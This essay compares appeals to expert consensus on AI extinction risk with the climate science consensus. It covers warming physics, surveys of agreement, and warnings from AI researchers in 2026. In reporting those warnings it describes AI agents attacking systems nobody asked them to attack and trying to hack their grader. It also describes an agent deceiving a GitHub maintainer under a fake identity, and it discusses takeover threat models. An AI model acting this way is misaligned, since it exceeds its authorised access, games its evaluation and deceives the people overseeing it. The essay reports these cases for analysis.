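# Appeals to Expert Consensus on AI Risk and the Comparison with Climate Science

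## What climate scientists agree on and how they came to agree

To appeal to expert consensus is to ask people who cannot judge a technical question to accept the specialists' answer. Campaigners for climate policy have done this for decades, most famously by saying that 97 percent of climate scientists hold humans responsible for global warming. People who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence now make similar appeals, citing polls of AI researchers, signed public statements and warnings from eminent scientists. Some of them compare anyone who dismisses the danger to a climate denier. Critics reply that climate scientists agree because of physics and more than a century of measurement, and that predictions about AI have no comparable basis.

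In the AI debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual work, or even more capable systems. The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Those who cite expert agreement about this danger include researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety. In 2023, the Center collected the signatures of hundreds of scientists and executives for a one-sentence statement about extinction. Many of them also cite the AI Impacts survey, led by the researcher Katja Grace, which has repeatedly polled people who publish at leading AI conferences.

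Climate science is the standard against which claims of expert consensus on AI risk are compared. A scientific consensus here means agreement among nearly all researchers qualified to judge a question, reached through published evidence and criticism. Climate scientists have such a consensus, but it covers less than many people who invoke it think.

### What the agreement covers

Climate scientists agree that the planet is warming and that human emissions of greenhouse gases are the main cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed the published research since 1988, reached the second conclusion slowly. A release from IOP Publishing compares the panel's successive wordings. In 1996 the panel wrote only that "the balance of evidence suggests" a human influence. By 2014 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant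 cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century, which in the panel's usage means a probability of at least 95 percent. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate an established fact.

Scientists agree much less beyond these two claims. They still argue over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. Warming at the low end would be a serious problem, and warming at the high end would be much worse. Estimates of the economic damage vary even more, since they depend on how well people adapt and on how much weight economists give to people not yet born. Physics cannot settle policy questions such as whether to tax carbon, subsidise alternatives or build nuclear plants. Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, regard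 the claim that humans cause warming as a minimal one, and think that repeated efforts to prove agreement on it distract from harder questions of values and policy.

### The physical evidence

In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall began passing radiant heat through tubes of gas. He found that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb it, while oxygen and nitrogen, which make up nearly all of the air, let it through. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used absorption data to calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by five or six degrees. Few of his colleagues believed him, and their doubts were reasonable. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported that changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a laboratory tube hardly altered how much heat got through. The gas already seemed to absorb all the heat it could, so adding more would have no effect.

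That objection stood for about half a century. It fails because the atmosphere has layers at different temperatures, and heat escapes to space from the height at which the air above is thin enough to let it out. Extra carbon dioxide raises that height, the air higher up is colder, and colder air radiates less. The planet then receives more energy from the Sun than it sends out, and it warms until the two balance again. Gilbert Plass and other physicists worked this out in the 1950s, using early computers and better measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation at low pressure.

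A standard approximation gives the size of the effect: F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one, and F is the extra heating in watts per square metre. A doubling yields about 3.7 watts. The rise so far, from around 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420 today, yields a little over 2. On its own, a doubling would warm the planet by slightly more than one degree. The rest of climate sensitivity comes from feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, melting ice exposes darker ground, and clouds change in ways that are still hard to compute. Most of the remaining disagreement over sensitivity is about clouds and does not concern the basic heating effect.

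Chemists can also tell where the added carbon came from. Fossil fuels are so old that they contain no carbon-14, and they are poor in carbon-13. The carbon dioxide in the air has been shifting toward that composition. Humans emit roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as accumulates in the atmosphere, and oceans and plants take up the rest, so no unknown natural source is needed to explain the increase.

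Several groups in the United States, Britain and Japan separately compile temperature records from weather stations, ships and buoys. Their records show that the decade from 2011 to 2020 was about 1.1 degrees Celsius warmer than the second half of the nineteenth century. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, distrusted these records, partly because many stations are in cities that have grown hotter as they grew larger. He assembled a team to build a new record from many more stations. In 2012 he announced that it matched the old ones and that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

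Surface temperatures alone cannot show why the surface is warming. If the cause were the ocean releasing stored heat, as happens for a year or so during an El Niño, the ocean would be cooling. Thousands of drifting floats that measure temperatures down to 2,000 metres have shown since the early 2000s that it is warming, and it has absorbed around nine tenths of the excess heat. Because the ocean and the surface are both warming, the climate system as a whole is gaining energy, which heat moving between water and air cannot explain.

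Scientists can distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by a brighter Sun by looking at the stratosphere, the layer that begins some ten to fifteen kilometres up. A brighter Sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom, whereas extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, because the gas there sheds heat to space more efficiently than it gains it from below. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this pattern in 1967, before anyone could check it from orbit, and satellites have since recorded it. The loss of ozone also cooled the lower stratosphere in the late twentieth century, so the clearest evidence comes from higher up, where carbon dioxide causes most of the cooling. Satellite measurements of the Sun's output since 1978 also show no rise that could explain the warming.

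### Counting the agreement

Consensus studies measure agreement in a field by rating its papers or polling its researchers. Researchers did these studies of climate science because politicians, journalists and organised campaigns described the field as divided, not because climate scientists were unsure whether they agreed.

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, made the first well-known count in 2004. She sorted 928 abstracts from refereed journals, published between 1993 and 2003, into six categories. Three quarters either explicitly endorsed a human cause for climate change or dealt with its impacts or ways of limiting it, which she counted as acceptance. The other quarter concerned methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the 928 rejected a human cause. *Science* first gave her search phrase as "climate change", then corrected it in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005)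 to "global climate change", a much narrower search. Her finding that no papers disagreed has held up better than her 75 percent figure. A team under John Cook, a researcher on climate communication, later used the same phrase to find and rate 894 papers from the same years. By the team's stricter rules, only 28 percent endorsed a human cause and 72 percent took no position, but again none rejected it.

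In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman wrote to 10,257 Earth scientists, nearly all in North America, and 3,146 replied. Of these, 82 percent thought human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Agreement rose with expertise, reaching 97.4 percent (75 of 77) among respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, had the lowest rate of agreement, at 47 percent.

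Critics have often objected to the sample of only 77, but restricting a survey to active specialists leaves a small group, and with a split of 75 to 2, sampling error is unlikely to bring the true figure below 90 percent. Non-response bias is also a risk, because seven in ten of the scientists surveyed never replied, and their views may differ from those of the scientists who did. The wording of the question seems to me a more serious weakness.

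A scientist who attributed a third of the warming to humans could honestly have called them a significant contributing factor, but the consensus is a stronger claim.

The famous 97 percent figure comes mainly from a 2013 study by Cook and his colleagues. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on a seven-point scale, from explicit statements that humans cause most of the warming to explicit statements that they cause less than half. Two people rated each abstract without seeing its authors or journal. They initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. After discussion they still disagreed on 16 percent, which a third person decided. The team then invited authors to rate their own papers based on the full text, and 1,200 of 8,547 responded.

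| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts, rated by volunteers | Full papers, rated by their authors |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 (32.6%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
| No position | 7,930 (66.4%) | 761 (35.5%) |
| Uncertain | 40 (0.3%) | counted under "no position" |
| Rejects | 78 (0.7%) | 39 (1.8%) |

The calculation leaves out papers whose abstracts took no position, and 3,896 of the remaining 4,014 abstracts is 97.1 percent. When scientists rated their own papers, the same method gave 97.2 percent. The figure therefore describes papers that take a position, and "97 percent of scientists" is a loose paraphrase. Most abstracts took no position, but leaving them out is defensible. Researchers seldom use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, and more than half of the papers with neutral abstracts endorsed a human cause, according to their authors' ratings.

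In 2014 the economist Richard Tol argued that the study's search terms had produced an unrepresentative sample, that many of the endorsing papers dealt with impacts or policy and offered no evidence about causes, and that the raters had been inconsistent. He estimated the remaining errors from the rate at which the raters had corrected one another, and put the consensus at about 91 percent. Cook's team replied that he had miscalculated by applying average error rates across categories of very unequal size. Endorsements outnumbered rejections by fifty to one, so assuming that even a small share of the larger group had been misclassified created some 300 rejecting papers that nobody could find in the literature.

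In 2016 Tol further argued that other surveys had found lower agreement. Cook, Oreskes, Doran and others replied jointly that his low figures came from groups such as economic geologists and from a self-selected set of people who reject the consensus. Among publishing climate scientists, they found agreement between 90 and 100 percent, depending on the question and on who counts as an expert. Tol's point about papers on the impacts of warming has some merit, because a biologist who studies fish in warmer water is not an authority on why the water is warmer. But he never disputed the main finding, and he wrote that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

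Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*. They drew 3,000 abstracts at random from 88,125 papers published since 2012, excluded 282 as unrelated to climate science, and found four that disputed the human cause. Agreement is 99.85 percent if every paper that does not object counts as agreeing. Cook's method, which excludes papers that take no position, gives 845 out of 849, or 99.53 percent. Lynas and colleagues prefer the broader definition. They borrow the geologist James Powell's argument that geologists rarely affirm plate tectonics in their papers, so a method that counts only affirmations could miss the consensus there too.

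Still, an abstract that takes no position is weak evidence of what its author believes, and only 19 of the 3,000 abstracts stated that humans are the primary cause. The study does provide good evidence of how rare dissent has become. The team also searched for dissent by ranking all 88,125 papers using words typical of the sceptical papers in Cook's collection, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and reading the top thousand abstracts. They found 28 sceptical papers.

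*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2009 survey but asked more specifically whether the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Of 153 climate experts whose credentials the team had independently confirmed, 98.7 percent said yes, including all of those with at least twenty papers on climate change in the previous five years. Agreement rose most in the fields that had been more doubtful. It went from 64 to 91 percent among meteorologists, according to SciTechDaily, and from 47 to 84 percent among economic geologists, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists*. The changed question may explain part of the rise, though stricter wording ought to have lowered agreement.

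The researchers who measure the climate consensus are a small, connected group. Cook co-authored the new survey, and he recalls in Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* that Doran used to forward critics of the 2009 study to him. The five studies are therefore less independent of one another than they might appear. Their methods do differ, though, so a reader who distrusts volunteers' ratings of abstracts can look at the polls instead.

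### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

None of these counts explains why the scientists agree, and experts have agreed for bad reasons before. From the 1950s to the 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. *When is consensus knowledge based?*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller, traces the error to several unconnected causes that all happened to favor the acid theory. An eminent researcher had published a supposed refutation of the theory that bacteria cause ulcers in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would have from one course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall had to infect himself with the bacterium in 1984 to be taken seriously, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

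Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists concealed major differences over safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

Miller argues that an outsider may therefore treat a consensus as evidence only when knowledge, rather than luck, shared bias or convenience, best explains it. He gives three conditions that together make this likely, each a matter of degree: the researchers share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence converge, and the people who agree are socially diverse.

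He requires shared standards, which he calls social calibration, so agreement on words alone does not count. His example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where all the delegates could sign the final document because they understood terms such as "family planning" differently. Climate scientists meet this requirement well on the cause of warming. They use the same equations for radiation, measure heating in the same unit and run their models through the same sets of experiments so that others can compare the results.

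Climate scientists have met the calibration condition less well on climate sensitivity. For most of the period from 1979 to 2021, the official range was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. In a 1998 study that Miller cites for comparison with Cairo, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues found that scientists kept the same numbers but changed what they meant by them. Calibration also matters for the surveys. The sociologist Steve Fuller, whom Miller discusses at length, treats agreement among poll respondents as the model of an accidental consensus, since pollsters do not check that everyone understands the question in the same way. A survey can only record a consensus that researchers have already built through shared work.

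Convergence of evidence, or consilience, means that independent kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion. Miller requires only apparent consilience, because scientists have no agreed formula for weighing different kinds of evidence. The available evidence has only to seem to agree, with nobody ignoring or suppressing results that do not. Measurements of absorption in a tube and readings from land thermometers, ocean floats and satellite observations of the stratosphere have few sources of error in common, so a fault in one would not recur in the others.

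Satellite data were a serious exception in the 1990s. They seemed to show almost no warming in the lower atmosphere, and sceptics cited them often. Climate scientists published on the discrepancy for years. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed in 1998 that the satellites had been losing altitude, which produced a false cooling, and in 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found a further error in the correction for the time of day at which the satellites passed overhead. With both errors corrected, the satellite data showed warming too. Miller's later book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), uses Brent Ranalli's term "hard-won" for this kind of consensus, which emerges only after vigorous debate and a thorough look at the alternatives.

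Social diversity matters because evidence can converge for the wrong reasons. Miller imagines a case in which every kind of study finds that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies funded them all. The evidence still appears to agree, but the funding explains that agreement better than knowledge does. On climate, the papers that Cook's team rated came from authors in 91 countries. Governments that depend on oil exports approve the IPCC's summaries line by line alongside island states threatened by rising seas. Exxon's own scientists reached the same view of carbon dioxide in the late 1970s and early 1980s, against the oil company's interest.

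The diversity of climate scientists has limits. Nine in ten of Doran's respondents in 2009 worked in the United States, and women and researchers from poor countries still write few of the papers on climate. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* points out that complete unanimity is a mild reason for suspicion, because a few people in any varied group will resist even compelling evidence, and their absence suggests that someone has silenced them. Lynas and colleagues did find sceptical papers published in peer-reviewed journals, on cosmic rays, the Sun and natural fluctuations.

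## The case for heeding AI experts as we heed climate scientists

Most people who accept that humans are warming the planet have never checked the evidence. They trust the scientists who have. Some AI researchers and commentators think the public should extend similar trust to the people who warn of catastrophe from AI. They usually make the argument in pieces, but put together it runs like this:

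1. Laypeople should defer to the best-qualified people about technical dangers that they cannot judge for themselves.
2. Many of the best-qualified people in AI warn that it could cause human extinction.
3. Society already accepts this kind of deference on climate change.
4. Governments waited for more certainty about climate change before doing much, and the delay was costly.
5. Therefore, the warnings about AI deserve a response comparable to the one that climate change gets.

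Accepting this argument only requires believing that the chance of AI killing everyone is large enough to justify precautions, even if that outcome is unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Most passengers would object without first asking to see the engineering.

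The history of climate policy also supports the argument. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, before the IPCC was willing to say even that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They mostly postponed such measures anyway, and more than half of humanity's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990. Defenders of the argument can therefore compare AI today with climate change in about 1990, when scientists expected harm that they could not yet clearly detect. This comparison is fairer than one with 2021, when climate scientists were nearly unanimous, although by 1990 physicists had understood for decades how carbon dioxide warms the planet.

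### Hinton, Hassabis and Chatonsky

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Within days he told Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He explained that people know to stop burning carbon to address climate change, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." He called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic" and asked developers to put comparable resources into safety. Anyone who deferred to Hinton in 2023 would have learned that the danger was serious, but little about how to reduce it.

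Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more concerned about delay. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian*, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and "can't afford the same delay with AI." He wanted to start with a scientific body like the IPCC, then add an international research centre like CERN, and perhaps one day an agency that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. He also said none of these analogies was "directly applicable". He thought the systems of 2023 posed no such risk, but the next few generations might.

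The fullest version of this argument is *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026), an essay for the Ethics Centre in Australia by a company director who invests in AI firms. Chatonsky thinks humanity has identified two civilisation-scale risks, climate change and AI, and is taking only the first seriously. He concedes to critics of the comparison that climate scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores, while the probability of losing control of AI is more uncertain and the mechanism is contested. But he thinks the worst outcome from AI would be harder to reverse and could arrive sooner. He proposes a panel modelled on the IPCC that would report about every six months, and he wants the burden of proof to fall on people who say everything is fine.

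That last step needs support, because anyone can predict a catastrophe, and most such predictions do not oblige everyone else to disprove them. Chatonsky answers that these predictions come from people like Hinton and the heads of AI companies. His case therefore depends on how credible these people are, and in the autumn of 2026 many more of them spoke up.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on the companies, though he did not call it fake. He argued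 that their researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon was not an ideal expert witness. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and not on safety. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that he had spent only about four months at Anthropic. His colleagues' replies mattered more. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and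 was not clearly on track to have one.

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers in general believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Newport quotes the post with alarm in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If Marks is right, the pattern resembles Doran and Zimmerman's survey finding that agreement about warming rose with expertise. But their finding came from survey responses, while Marks was giving his impression of his industry. Seniority at an AI company is also a poor measure of expertise on extinction. At Anthropic, the most senior people include founders who left OpenAI to start a company they presented as more safety-minded.

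Paul Christiano gave his own warning that same week, as he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment, and he thought most people could die as a result. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*.

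On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, if similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet. Both reasons refer to events that outsiders can investigate, unlike Hubinger's percentage.

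Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not want to halt training, whereas Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei still told CNN the day after his essay appeared, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo records. The two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy, just as climate scientists who agree about warming can disagree about nuclear power.

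By October the press was comparing AI with climate change. An article by the journalist Chico Harlan, published in The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), described both as frightening and human-caused, and said that one of them had raced to the forefront of the global conversation. These similarities are real, but they concern where the threats come from and how people feel about them, and two threats can be alike in both ways yet rest on very different evidence.

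Hinton and Christiano spoke again at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November. Christiano opened by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and running the world as humans do now, with anyone trying to stop them as powerless as a person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

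*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton supported this with a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and used a fake identity to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable. Hinton admitted that for most of his career he had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He pointed out that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

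A week later, on a podcast, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he was speaking as a private citizen. He also said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people shared this view.

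### How much one expert's word is worth

People often defer to individual experts, and they are usually right to. A patient can reasonably accept one doctor's diagnosis because the doctor has treated similar cases, has seen how they turned out, and relies on research that others have tested. In a 2001 paper on how novices should choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested looking at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with them. Hinton and Christiano have excellent credentials. Their track records are less informative, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction and skill at building AI is different from skill at forecasting its effects on the world.

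*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own fields, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. Tetlock's best-known work concerned politics and economics, so it is only suggestive about AI. The objection to distant forecasts also applies less to the warnings of 2026, which cover ten years or less. Those warnings are still hard to check. Christiano, for example, gave about a 90% chance that there would be no AI takeover by November 2027, so the absence of one by then would do little to show that his estimate was wrong.

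AI researchers are experts on only some of the questions behind a prediction of extinction. Someone who makes such a prediction has to judge how fast models will improve and whether they will be misaligned, but also how well humans could resist them and whether governments will step in first. Coxon knows a great deal about how fast models improve, but no AI researcher has special insight into what Congress or Beijing will do. Climate scientists deal with a similar problem by calculating the warming for each of several possible emissions paths, without predicting which one governments will choose. A p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, usually combines all these judgments into one number. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because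 the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Christiano's coin flip is clearer than most p(doom) figures because he specified that it applies to development at full speed.

The best-known estimates do not even describe the same event. Chatonsky reports Hinton's figure and Axios reports Amodei's, which dates from 2025.

| Who | What might happen | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
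| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, in his lecture | AI takeover, with development at full speed | 3 years | About 50% |
| Christiano, on the podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

Boeing's imaginary head of safety would draw on records of past failures, whereas the AI figures often reflect how little anyone knows. In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). He still called 10 percent reasonable a month later, which is consistent because some guesses are better than others. But a guess is a different kind of statement from the IPCC's "extremely likely", which the panel's authors agreed on after assessing the published research. Other researchers guess very differently.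 The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A layperson who defers to the experts still has to choose among these estimates.

None of this shows that the warnings are wrong. Arrhenius was right about carbon dioxide when few of his colleagues believed him. But an outsider could not have known he was right from his confidence, and the matter was settled only by calculations that other physicists could repeat. Hubinger gave his 10 percent estimate as a personal judgement, so there is no calculation for others to repeat.

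An explicit argument lets outsiders judge which steps seem weak. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung notes that researchers' warnings typically came without systematic arguments and tries to supply one. Dung argues that companies could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition means someone will, that aligning such a system looks technically hard, and that a misaligned system would have reason to seize power whatever its goals. Economists and historians can assess the claim about competition as well as any AI researcher can. But how hard alignment will be is a technical question, and laypeople still have to ask experts like Hubinger about it.

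### Builders who warn against their own product

Defenders of the argument also reply that a warning from someone who builds AI should count for more than the same warning from a bystander, because people usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Chatonsky calls such a warning "a signal worth weighting heavily". American courts reason similarly when they admit some hearsay they would otherwise exclude, on the ground that a reasonable person would say something so damaging to their own interests only if they believed it. The findings of Exxon's scientists on carbon dioxide are more persuasive for the same reason.

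The reply is most convincing for people who gave something up. Hinton left his job, and Coxon resigned before his first shares in Anthropic vested, according to paddo. It is less convincing for employees who stay, and critics suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Some also ask why anyone who believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would keep building AI. Coxon answered that his colleagues expected someone less careful to build it if they stopped. People can sincerely believe this, even if it is a bad reason to continue.

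However, a warning that goes against a builder's own interest is good evidence that the builder believes it, but much weaker evidence that it is correct. The number of Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon also partly reflects whom the company hires. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, so its staff were probably more worried about AI than most researchers before they arrived.

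Newport, a computer scientist, says that he and many others without ties to Silicon Valley do not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He considers the models' abilities too uneven and limited. But AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which is evidence that they are less limited than he thinks. Christiano cites these results as one reason for his alarm. Newport agrees that agents with hacking tools and no supervision are dangerous, and he wants companies to stop developing them.

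Insiders are much more believable when they describe what they can see for themselves. Hubinger's 10 percent is an opinion about the future, but he also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He leads the team that would write one, and the admission embarrasses his employer, so a layperson has good reason to believe him.

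## The case that AI risk lacks the evidence behind climate science

Many people who dismiss Hubinger's 10 percent estimate accept nearly everything climate scientists say about warming, and they see no inconsistency in that. A climate scientist can explain where a projection comes from, but these critics doubt that an AI researcher can do the same for odds of extinction.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a detailed version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would believe them without asking for evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI because most published probabilities come from some method, so even a guess looks sounder than a vague worry when it is stated as a number.

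### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, a tested theory and personal judgement. Most estimates of risk use past frequencies. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only a fifth or so. Human extinction caused by AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

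A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate how often asteroid impacts big enough to end civilisation occur, even though no one has observed one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI researchers have no comparable equations for technological progress or for how governments behave. Some have estimated the computing power that AGI needs by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and the estimate doesn't address whether humans would stay in control.

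Forecasters are then left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money on offer for success, and few changed their minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

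| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records are a poor way to choose between forecasters of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while a second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand, yet would score almost as well overall, because the two disagree on only a small share of events and their scores barely differ on those. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion. In general, if the second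 forecaster's floor is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. A superforecaster's success with elections therefore does little to show whether the risk from AI is 1 percent or one in a million.

Climate projections do much better by the same standard. Meteorologists have long records of heatwaves and floods. There is no earlier case of a civilisation doubling its carbon dioxide, but past climates are a partial substitute. At the height of the last ice age, the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the planet was several degrees colder. More importantly, climate scientists have a tested theory, based on the same physics that predicted the cooling of the stratosphere. They also use judgement, for instance when they combine several kinds of evidence into a range for climate sensitivity, but physics and measurement limit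 their choices.

Climate science's advantage in evidence shrinks when the question shifts from how much the planet will warm to what disasters will follow. People who estimate the chance that warming will wipe out humanity have no reference class and no tested theory of how societies collapse, and neither do people who estimate it for AI. The scientific consensus on climate change does not include an estimate of extinction risk. The contrast is therefore sharpest between human-caused warming, which scientists have measured, and AI extinction, which is a prediction, and it is much weaker between the worst outcomes of each.

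### What unreliable numbers justify

Defenders of the warnings can accept almost all of this and still object that a risk nobody can estimate can't be called small. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent has no better foundation than the AI experts' 3 percent. Ignorance is part of Coxon's reason for alarm. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we don't yet know how to safely control them".

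Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about the uncertainty. They do not offer a low p(doom) of their own, though they suspect the published ones are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They object to governments acting on the numbers. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the people who want restrictions must justify them. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Amodei concedes some of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

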